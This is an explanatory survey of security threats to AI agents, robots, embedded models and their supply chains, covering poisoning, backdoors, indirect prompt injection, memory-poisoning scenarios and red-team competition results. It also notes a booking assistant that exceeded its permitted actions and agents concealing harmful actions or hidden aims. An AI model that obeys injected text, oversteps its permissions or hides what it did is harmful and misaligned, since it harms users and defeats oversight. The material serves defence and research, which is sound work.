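# Security of agentic, multi-agent, embedded and robotic AI systems and of their supply chains: threats, defences and evidence

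## The systems, their components and the ways they can be attacked

AI security is the study of how people attack systems that contain machine-learning models, and how designers can stop those attacks or limit the damage. For a long time most such systems only sorted things, such as spam from ordinary email, or answered questions in text. Newer ones also take actions such as booking flights, running code, handing work to one another and steering machines. Their makers usually assemble them from data, models, software and chips that other organisations supply. An attacker can therefore attack the running system through anything it reads or senses, or tamper with one of its parts long before anyone switches the system on.

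### Four kinds of system

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If someone tricks it into giving a harmful answer, the answer has no further effect until a person acts on it. An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, such as calling tools, and using their results. *Security and Privacy Aspects of Embodied AI and Robotics* (Rebstock and Caras) gives the example of an assistant that books travel and needs the user's passwords and credit card to do it. When an agent has tools, a wrong output can lead directly to a purchase or a deleted file. Memory can also delay an attack's effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and document retrieval took effect only when the agent later recalled the planted text. A test on the day the text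 arrives can miss such an attack.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, share memory or delegate tasks to one another. The travel assistant might leave the hotel search to one agent and the payment to another. The payment agent then acts on text that came from a stranger's website but reaches it as a message from inside the system. Errors can spread the same way without an attacker. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the government of New South Wales, warns of agents that copy or accept another agent's mistake until the group reaches a false consensus.

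Embedded AI is a model that runs inside a device with little memory, power or computing capacity. Rebstock and Caras give the example of a hospital room whose sensors adjust the lights and monitor the patient's vital signs. Engineers shrink the model to fit the device, usually by storing each of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 and removing redundant ones (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*). Security checks have to share the little capacity that remains. The device also sits in a ward, a home or a street, where a stranger may be able to open it or connect to it. Strangers rarely have such access to the data centre that runs a chatbot.

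Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world. Moxi, for example, is a hospital robot that runs errands not directly involving patients. Movement adds a feedback loop to such systems. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot estimates its surroundings from a camera image, makes a plan and moves, which changes the scene that the camera records next. A small error in one image alters the movement, which alters the next image, so the error can grow. Collisions are irreversible, and the robot may have only milliseconds to reject bad data.

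These categories overlap. A hospital robot that runs a small obstacle detector on its own hardware, uses an agent to plan its rounds and exchanges messages with the other robots on the floor has the weaknesses of all four.

### The supply chain

The AI supply chain comprises the datasets, pretrained models, software components, tools and hardware from which developers build an AI system. In simplified form it runs:

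dataset → pretrained model → fine-tuned model → software and tools → chip → deployed system

A pretrained model has learned general patterns from a large dataset. Developers often download one from a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face) and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

| Stage | A change an attacker might make | How later stages inherit it |
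|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Plant examples or falsify labels | Every model that trains on the data learns from them |
| Pretrained model | Alter the model's numbers, or hide code in its file | Fine-tuning starts from the altered numbers; the code runs when a developer loads the file |
| Fine-tuned model | Plant examples in the smaller dataset, or tamper with the shrinking step | Every product that uses this version carries the change |
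| Software and tools | Publish an impostor package or a misleading tool description | The package runs with the developer's permissions; the description steers the agent's choices |
| Chip | Hide a malicious change in the design or manufacture | Sound software on the chip can still produce wrong results |
| Deployed system | Feed it hostile content or signals | The system's users, and any other system that relies on its output, receive the result |

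Early tampering is attractive to attackers because one planted change can reach many products, including those whose makers never dealt with the attacker. Later development does not reliably remove the change. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model rather than building a new one, and Liu and colleagues cite an attack called INFUSE whose hidden behaviour persists through it. A check at one stage also does not establish that earlier stages were secure. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in several other countries, notes that a checksum or digital signature confirms only that data match what the source published. The check still passes if someone altered the data before publication.

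In practice, the stages in this sequence overlap. Training also relies on software and chips, so a tampered library can do damage at the first stage.

### Five basic attacks

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. An attacker might relabel harmless files as malicious in a virus detector's training set, so that the detector raises false alarms. Poisoning can reduce accuracy in general or affect only a few cases that the attacker picked. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attacker needs to control only a subset of the training data.

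A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram recount a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a model classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign bore a yellow square. The attacker takes care to preserve the model's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, so good scores on ordinary tests are poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning data or by directly changing the model or the training code.

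Adversarial inputs are inputs altered to make a model err, without any change to the model itself. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus, and the model labelled the result an ostrich, though a person would have noticed no difference. Other researchers have fooled models with physical objects, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. Calculating the noise precisely requires knowledge of the model's internals, but attackers without it can estimate the noise by sending the model many queries, or calculate it on a different model and reuse it.

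Tampered components are software, model files or hardware that someone has altered before the developer receives them. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 attackers uploaded a package to Python's public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The installer used the public copy by default, and the fake package collected usernames and personal files and sent them out. Model files carry a similar risk when they are saved in formats such as Python's pickle, which can run code when the model is loaded. This practice is called unsafe serialization.

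Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent then follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the application. The applicant needs no direct access to the system. An attack can do more harm when the agent has more tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

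### Instructions and data in a language model

Indirect prompt injection works because of how language models operate. A model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved web page into one sequence, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

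This expression does not specify who wrote each token or what authority the writer had. Developers can put markers around outside content and train the model to give that content less weight. Both measures help, but the markers are also text in the same sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that may fail when the wording is unfamiliar.

David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separate input for untrusted text. He thinks prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that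 an outsider can trick it into using. His argument does not rule out protection outside the model. If ordinary code refuses every payment to an unknown account, for example, the refusal holds whatever text the model produces.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness in robots through their cameras. Liu and colleagues distinguish printed signs, which the robot reads correctly but wrongly accepts as commands, from visual patterns that make it misread the scene. More accurate perception would help against the patterns but not the signs. A sign's wording may be harmless, but it still should not override the user's request.

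### Attackers, access and aims

Many of these attacks require no break-in. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub or write a web page that an agent may later visit, and a bystander can hold a sign in front of a robot. Other attacks need a position inside the supply chain, such as a job at a data-labelling firm or a chip factory. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, regardless of their access to it. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary queries reveal, and gray-box in between. White-box attackers are uncommon in practice, but testers study them to learn how well a defence works in the worst case.

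Attackers may want to steal passwords, personal records or the model itself. They may also want to sabotage a system, for example by slowing it down or flooding its operators with false alarms. Another aim is an unauthorised action, such as a payment or a changed file. Truong-Le and colleagues coded this as an aim in 52 of the 70 attacks on tools and their interfaces that they catalogued. If the system can move, physical harm also becomes a direct aim.

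Attackers often get in far from where the damage occurs. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks, the technique, the path through the system and the final effect. A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, and an attack surface is a place where an attacker can first act. For the robot and the sign, the attack surface is the text in the scene, the technique is prompt injection, the path leads through the plan to the motors, and the effect may be a collision. A designer who looked only at the motors would miss the easiest place to intervene.

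### Attacks and accidents

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) keeps to the older engineering usage, in which safety means protection from unintentional harm and security means protection from deliberate harm by an adversary. A robot that hits an obstacle because it overlooked it in poor light has had an accident, but the same collision is a security failure if someone stuck a patterned patch on the obstacle to hide it.

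The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case from August 2026 in which an assistant, asked to book gym classes, reserved them beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The account involves no attacker, so this was an accident, but an agent with enough permission to do this by mistake also has enough to do it on an attacker's behalf. Least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions its task needs, limits the harm from both accidents and attacks.

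### How the ITU frames the field

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, develops technical standards in study groups, whose standing assignments are called "Questions". Question 16/17, on AI security, belongs to Study Group 17, which handles security. The ITU announced the Question's approval in *TSB Circular 133* (2026), dated 27 April.

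Its first study item covers the basic risks in agentic, multi-agent, embedded, embodied and robotic AI, ways to reduce them, and supply-chain risks in datasets, models, hardware and software. It excludes risks specific to big data, cloud computing, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers. Some of these topics are left to other Questions; agent identity, for instance, falls under Question 10/17. In a real incident, the excluded risks are hard to separate from the included ones, because an agent usually runs in a cloud and uses someone's credentials.

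The Question also distinguishes four dimensions of AI security: protecting AI systems, using AI to improve cybersecurity, countering criminal use of AI, and handling the risks that arise when a sector such as healthcare adopts it. Attacks on agents, robots and their suppliers fall mainly under the first. The ITU stresses that security for embedded AI must stay lightweight, and it highlights physical-world risks for embodied AI. The Question covers system failures and misuse as well as deliberate attacks, so its scope is wider than NIST's, which excludes flaws that cause problems without an adversary.

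### Attack success rate and the kinds of evidence

Analysis means reasoning from how a system works. It can show that an attack is possible, or that a defence holds under certain assumptions, as in the argument about tokens above, but it cannot show how often the attack will succeed.

Controlled experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. This rate depends on what the tester counts as the goal. Liu and colleagues list three conditions for a malicious command to a robot to succeed: the model must accept it, the planner must turn it into a suitable plan, and the machine must be able to carry out the plan. If the model accepts 80 of 100 commands, the planner turns 50 into suitable plans and the robot carries out 20, the success rate is 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on which stage counts as success. A tester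 who counts every command the model accepts as a success overstates the physical danger.

Low success rates can understate the risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from failure may do better. NIST notes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones, so the strength of the simulated attacker matters as much as the measured success rate. Smith and Ingram caution that attacks that work in the laboratory can fail outside it.

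Measurements of what people have published or deployed show exposure to attack. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. This shows that attackers upload such files, but not how many people loaded one. Incident reports show that an attack or failure happened and what harm it caused. They are a poor guide to frequency, because victims miss some attacks and don't report others.

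Reviews of this research show where it is thin. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 concern perception and sensors, and only 2 concern the context and memory that a robot's model draws on. Liu and colleagues stress that these counts reflect how much researchers have studied each area. A rarely studied weakness may be just as dangerous in practice as a well-studied one.

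## Threat models and risk taxonomies

A threat model is a written account of how someone could attack a particular system. A risk taxonomy sorts the attacks that people have found or imagined across many systems. Designers often use a taxonomy as a checklist while they build a threat model. This can help them notice attacks they had overlooked, but they need the threat model to determine whether those attacks could work against their own system.

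### A worked example: the office agent

Designers first list the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, alter or use. They draw the parts of the system and mark the trust boundaries between them. Next they identify plausible attackers and the access each has, and trace paths from that access to the assets. Finally, they choose controls that block those paths and record the remaining risk.

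Suppose an agent works for one employee of a small firm. It reads incoming email, searches a shared folder, keeps notes between sessions and can send files. It can also install skills from a public registry. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability.

The assets include the mailbox, the confidential files and the agent's login credentials. The agent's notes are also an asset because they shape its later work, as is its authority, because colleagues will trust a message sent from the employee's address.

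Truong-Le and colleagues list seven trust boundaries common in agents, and six of them occur here. The seventh, between one agent and another, would appear if the firm added a second agent.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who could exploit it | A possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the model's input | Text from strangers | Anyone who knows the address | Mark mail as outside content |
| Shared folder to the model's input | Documents | A colleague, or an outsider whose document someone saved | Limit who can add files |
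| Saved notes to a new session | The agent's earlier conclusions | Anyone whose text influenced the earlier session | Record where each note came from |
| Registry to the office computer | A skill's instructions and code | The skill's author, or someone who takes over the author's account | Approve each skill and fix its version |
| Agent to the computer it runs on | Commands and skill code | The same people | Run code in isolation, away from credentials |
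| Agent to the sending tool | A recipient, a file and a message | Anyone who has already influenced the agent | Check recipient and file in ordinary code |

A fraudster who has only the employee's email address can try the most direct attack, which is to email a request for a confidential price list. If the model wrongly treats the request as an instruction, the agent finds the file and sends it. This works only if the agent can read text from strangers, access confidential files and send them outside the firm.

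A hostile skill's code can instead run during installation, read the credentials and transmit them. The model makes no decision in this attack, so neither an email filter nor a better-trained model would help.

An attacker can also use the agent's notes for a slower attack. The attacker sends an email that persuades the agent to record a false address for the firm's accountant in its notes. Nothing leaves the firm that day. At the end of the month, an employee asks the agent to send the accounts to the accountant. The request is genuine and the file is the right one, but the agent sends the file to the attacker. If the confirmation screen shows only "Send accounts to accountant", the employee will probably approve it.

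A recipient list that only the employee can edit, enforced by ordinary code in the sending tool, blocks both email attacks. It does not stop the skill, whose code can open its own network connection, so the firm also needs to isolate that code and restrict its network access. Even with both measures, an attacker may control an approved recipient's mailbox, and hostile text can still lead the agent to delete a file or give the employee a false summary.

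### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks. It worked with more than 100 researchers and practitioners on its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Each entry below uses OWASP's name for the risk and gives an example involving the office agent.

| Entry | How it could arise in the office agent |
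|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email replaces the task that the employee set |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent leaks a file through its legitimate sending tool |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone uses the agent's login to open folders the task never required |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A skill contains hostile instructions or code |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text from a message ends up running as a command |
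| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The false note about the accountant alters a later task |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message appears to come from the firm's payment agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong total passes into payments, accounts and tax forms |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades the employee to approve a harmful action |
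| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, and conceals this |

The entries overlap. The theft of the price list, for example, involves both a hijacked goal and a misused tool. Some entries describe a cause, such as a bad supplier, while others describe how damage spreads. The evidence behind them also varies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the article by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announcing the list, names an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for insecure communication between agents or for cascading failures.

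On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its separate list for applications built on language models. In order, the risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (which includes running up the victim's computing bill), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the similarity search that selects documents for the model, and improper output handling. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti, the language-model list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model becomes an actor with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the office agent.

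Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, links the two lists. OWASP attributes it to too much functionality, permission or autonomy. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by Respan, a company that sells testing tools, gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it. Applying the principle of least privilege would remove the extension's permission to send.

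For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP checked its experts' votes against incident records for the first time. Invicti reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents, found enough detail to classify 6,639, and based three-quarters of the ranking on the vote and one-quarter on the incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and OWASP concluded that voters had underestimated the risk.

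Both explanations are plausible, but OWASP resolved each disagreement in favour of the source that showed more danger. The incident counts alone are not enough to confirm that defensive work explains the shortage of injection cases. Cases may also be missing because victims fail to notice an injected instruction, or record only the data leak that followed. A false answer that causes public embarrassment is probably easier to find and classify.

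### Eight classes and six stages

In their November 2026 review, Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. They assigned each attack to one class according to the mechanism that makes it work. Several of the attacks exploit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

| Class | Attacks | Share of attacks | Sources covering it | Deciding feature |
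|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.1% | 38 | The agent treats data as instructions |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 24.6% | 21 | Someone manipulates a tool or its description |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 12.0% | 21 | The attack cannot work without stored or retrieved content |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 6.3% | 12 | The compromise depends on contact between agents |
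| Backdoors | 19 | 6.7% | 14 | A trigger activates planted behaviour |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 8.5% | 10 | The attack exploits the agent's ability to operate a computer or run code |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 18.0% | 17 | A reusable component carries the attack |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 3.9% | 4 | Someone alters the agent's goals or the steps of its plan |

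The totals depend on when two attacks count as different. Truong-Le and colleagues counted attacks as the same if they differed only in wording, target model or final damage. Hostile instructions in a web page and in an email could count as one attack if both exploited the same confusion of instructions with data. A single skill file could count as two attacks, one relying on the model following the file's text and the other on the file's code.

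They also describe the life of an attack in six stages, which the false accountant's address illustrates well:

1. Insertion: the attacker sends the email.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent opens it.
3. Interpretation and planning: the model accepts the address as fact and decides to save it.
4. Activation and action: weeks later, the agent sends the accounts to that address.
5. Persistence and propagation: the note remains, and the agent may copy the address into the firm's contact list.
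6. Detection, containment and recovery: someone notices, blocks further messages and removes every copy of the address.

Real attacks don't have to follow this order exactly. In this one, some of the persistence comes before activation, because the note has to last until the end of the month.

Many attacks that do not target memory are also delayed in this way. In the review, 53 of the 70 attacks on tools took effect when the agent selected or used the tool, which may be long after someone wrote the hostile description. All 19 backdoors took effect only when triggered. By contrast, 52 of the 57 prompt injection attacks took effect as the agent processed the text. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that some of these patterns follow from their definitions. For example, they would not have classed an attack without a trigger as a backdoor.

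A tool can also pass review and then change, so the firm would need to recheck it after each update. To trace a delayed attack, the firm would need records that link a harmful action in December to the email that triggered it in November.

### Other ways to divide the field

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogue threats that arise specifically when agents work together. They wrote a long technical description of such systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for weaknesses in each part. A specialist in agentic AI then reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates this produced. The catalogue has 193 main threats in nine categories: the link between agents and their tools, data leaks, injection, uncertain identity or origin, poisoned memory, unpredictable behaviour, abuse of trust, weaknesses in timing and monitoring, and workflow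 design.

The method is good at finding details that attack papers tend to neglect. Several entries concern the screens on which people approve an agent's actions. For example, a button marked "Update customer record" may conceal a direct change to a live database. A workflow of five agents may present five approval requests for what the user regards as one operation, until the user stops reading them. But the method does not show that anyone has carried out these attacks, and some entries overlap, such as two that describe suggestions that run tools without the user's knowledge.

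Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 security frameworks against the catalogue on a scale of 1 to 3. OWASP's agentic work ranked first with 65.3% coverage, but the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any one category. Both results can hold if the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, and a framework that scored 1 on every threat would still receive 33%. On that reading, 65.3% does not mean that OWASP addresses two-thirds of the threats.

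A single heading can also hide how an attack moves through a system. In September, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, proposed describing each threat along four dimensions, based on 66 studies:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system affected, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, and P is the security property it violates, such as confidentiality or, for a robot, physical safety. A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a supervisor with several workers. Each dimension can hold several labels.

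The A dimension separates described threats from tested ones. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with public code, data or other materials and found that most of the work concerned prompts, memory and tools in single agents. Long-running attacks and complex groups of agents received less attention. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps apply to their sample, which excluded experiments without public materials. Their notation omits the order of events, so a defender would still need something like the six stages to reconstruct an attack.

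MITRE ATLAS describes what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of methods used in conventional computer intrusions. ATLAS distinguishes tactics (an attacker's immediate purposes) from techniques (the means of achieving them). A security team can therefore record an incident as a sequence of techniques and compare it with others. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an online cross-reference between these schemes, lists prompt injection under the ATLAS identifier AML.T0051.

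NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, in the 2025 edition that Nguyen and colleagues cite, separates predictive from generative AI, then classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers poisoned training data and altered images as well as attacks on agents, but gives less detail about how deceiving an agent leads to the use of a particular tool. Robots require further distinctions, and Liu and colleagues divide their taxonomy into twelve attack surfaces.

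Anyone who combines these schemes has to record which edition of each they use, because a code's meaning can change between editions. Respan points out that LLM06 meant excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 list but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. For the same reason, OWASP's new edition cross-references fixed versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS.

### One attack under several headings

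The false accountant's address shows how far the labels can diverge. Applied to that one attack, the definitions in each scheme lead to these headings:

| Scheme | Likely heading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt Injection | The 2026 entry includes injections that persist in memory |
| OWASP, agentic list | Memory and Context Poisoning | A stored falsehood changes a later task |
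| Truong-Le and colleagues | Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack depends on the saved note |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Memory poisoning or injection | Both categories fit |
| Baek and colleagues | Memory and tools; the boundary between agent and email service; integrity and confidentiality | The scheme permits several labels |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, as one technique in a sequence | ATLAS records the attacker's steps |
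| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | The instruction arrives in content that the agent reads |

A small change in an attack can change its category. If the email had caused the agent to send the accounts at once, Truong-Le and colleagues would have classed the attack as prompt injection, while the NIST label would have stayed the same. A team may concentrate on incoming mail if it files the case under prompt injection, or review the agent's notes if it files it under memory poisoning. OWASP's excessive agency category also fits, and it draws attention to the unchecked sending tool, where the firm could have stopped the attack regardless of how it began.

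### The limits of counting and classifying attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues state that their counts describe the literature, not how often attacks occur or how much damage they do. Even within the literature, the ranking depends on whether one counts attacks or sources. Attacks on tools form the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection appears in the most sources. The tool class has 3.3 attacks per source that covers it, compared with 1.5 for prompt injection. When attacks are counted, a topic on which each paper lists many variants will look larger than one on which many papers study the same few.

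The classification involves judgement. Two coders read the sources independently and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Of the 367 distinct attack identifiers they produced, only 164 (45%) appeared in both sets. Some of the mismatch arose because one coder recorded a single attack where the other recorded several.

For 159 of the shared attacks, both coders had also assigned a class, and they chose the same one in 78.6% of cases. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

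κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement on attacks was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable and implies chance agreement of roughly 15%, but it covers only the 159 attacks that both coders had found. They agreed on 125 of these (78.6%), or about a third of the 367 identifiers. They agreed less about defences, choosing the same answer in only 40.9% of cases when they recorded which part of a system a safeguard protects.

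Truong-Le and colleagues describe one of the disagreements over class, in which a backdoored agent misbehaved while using a tool. One coder classed this as an attack on tools because the harm appeared there, and the other as a backdoor because a planted trigger had caused it. A resolver chose the backdoor class under a rule that the cause takes priority over where the harm appears. The resolver settled the other disagreements by similar rules and by returning to the sources, which made the final set of 284 consistent. A team with different rules for splitting and sorting attacks could reach a different total and different shares from the same 98 sources.

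## Controlled tests of prompt injection against single agents

Researchers estimate how likely an agent is to obey a hostile email by running controlled tests, in which they attack the agent many times under fixed conditions and record how often the attack works. A firm cannot work out this likelihood for its own agent from counts of published attacks. Most controlled tests involve one agent that reads text on a computer. Testing attacks that spread between agents, or that use signs in a robot's surroundings, requires different set-ups.

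### How an injection test works

A tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's email. One of the emails contains the attacker's task, such as sending a price list to an outside address. The mailbox and the sending tool are simulated, so a successful attack harms nobody. The tester also needs a rule for when an attack counts as successful, such as when the agent calls the sending tool with the attacker's address.

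AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, set the pattern for later tests. It grades separately whether the agent completed the user's task, known as utility, and whether it carried out the attacker's. Testers need both grades because an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked. Reflection, an AI company that publishes its models for anyone to download, reports an example in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On tasks taken from AgentDojo, the model Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed only 1.2% of injections, but it also completed only 61% of the user tasks when nobody attacked it.

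AgentDojo tests agents that call tools through text. Later benchmarks extended the method to web browsing (WASP) and to operating a computer through its screen (OS-Harm), and AgentDyn followed in 2026. In November 2026, Reflection reported results for eleven downloadable models on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each model was tested in 949 AgentDojo episodes containing the same planted message, which was written to look as if it came from the user. Five models followed the message in less than 1% of episodes, while one, Inkling 1T, followed it in 43.4%. AgentDojo's standard attack can still expose a weak model, but it no longer reveals much about the differences between strong ones.

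The scoring method can change the measured success rate even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same 14,560 runs. They gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. Success rates also depend on the task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a success rate of 65.1% over 3,000 trials on industrial paperwork such as customs classification. Attacks that aimed to falsify output worked best, reaching 97% on predictive maintenance. In those attacks the model only has to write something false, whereas an attack on an office agent usually has to produce a particular action. The two studies' rates therefore don't show which system is safer.

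### A public competition with 13 models

Fixed messages cannot show what a creative attacker would try next, so some testers invite the public to attack. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in collaboration with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

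Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email or home automation, fifteen involved writing code, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of content that the agent would read. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In one, they had to make the agent mark an urgent contract email as read and omit it from its summary for the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

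Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks worked most often on tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios used to compare models, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A model's score on a hard science test did not reliably predict its resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

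These rates depend on two scoring choices. First, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. The higher figure is more relevant to a firm that cares more about the missing file than the misleading summary. Second, participants could try an attack, see the response and decide whether to submit it for judging, and every attempt they didn't submit counted as a failure. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

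The test favoured the attackers in other ways. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email usually has neither advantage. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models, and disabled step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. But each attack had only one turn to work, so participants could not build on the agent's first response. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

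### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful ones against every model in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks a strong model may be able to break many weaker ones with little extra work, but practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one. The sample of 44 is small, and participants sometimes adapted one another's ideas across models, which may exaggerate the transfer rates.

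Attacks also carried over between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analysed 1,433 winning attacks from another contest, AgentBeats, and similarly found that a false executive approval could fool an expenses agent and an industrial purchasing agent in much the same way. A developer who tests only the attacks thought typical of one business could miss those that carry over from others.

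### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan ran an earlier contest in 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants made more than 62,000 successful attacks, and The Decoder reported an average success rate of 12.7%. Zou, one of the organisers, reported a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%, in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Different denominators may explain much of the gap, as they may in the 2026 results.

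The models tested in the March paper are now old. Gray Swan held further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and in November Reflection was co-sponsoring a public bounty for attacks on complete agent products. Developers also use attacks from these contests to test new models before release. According to TechFeed, a benchmark built with Gray Swan and the two governments' institutes contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. On the new benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust so far on the same benchmark. Its successor, Fable 5.2, was already out when Mowshowitz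 (2026) reviewed the new model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

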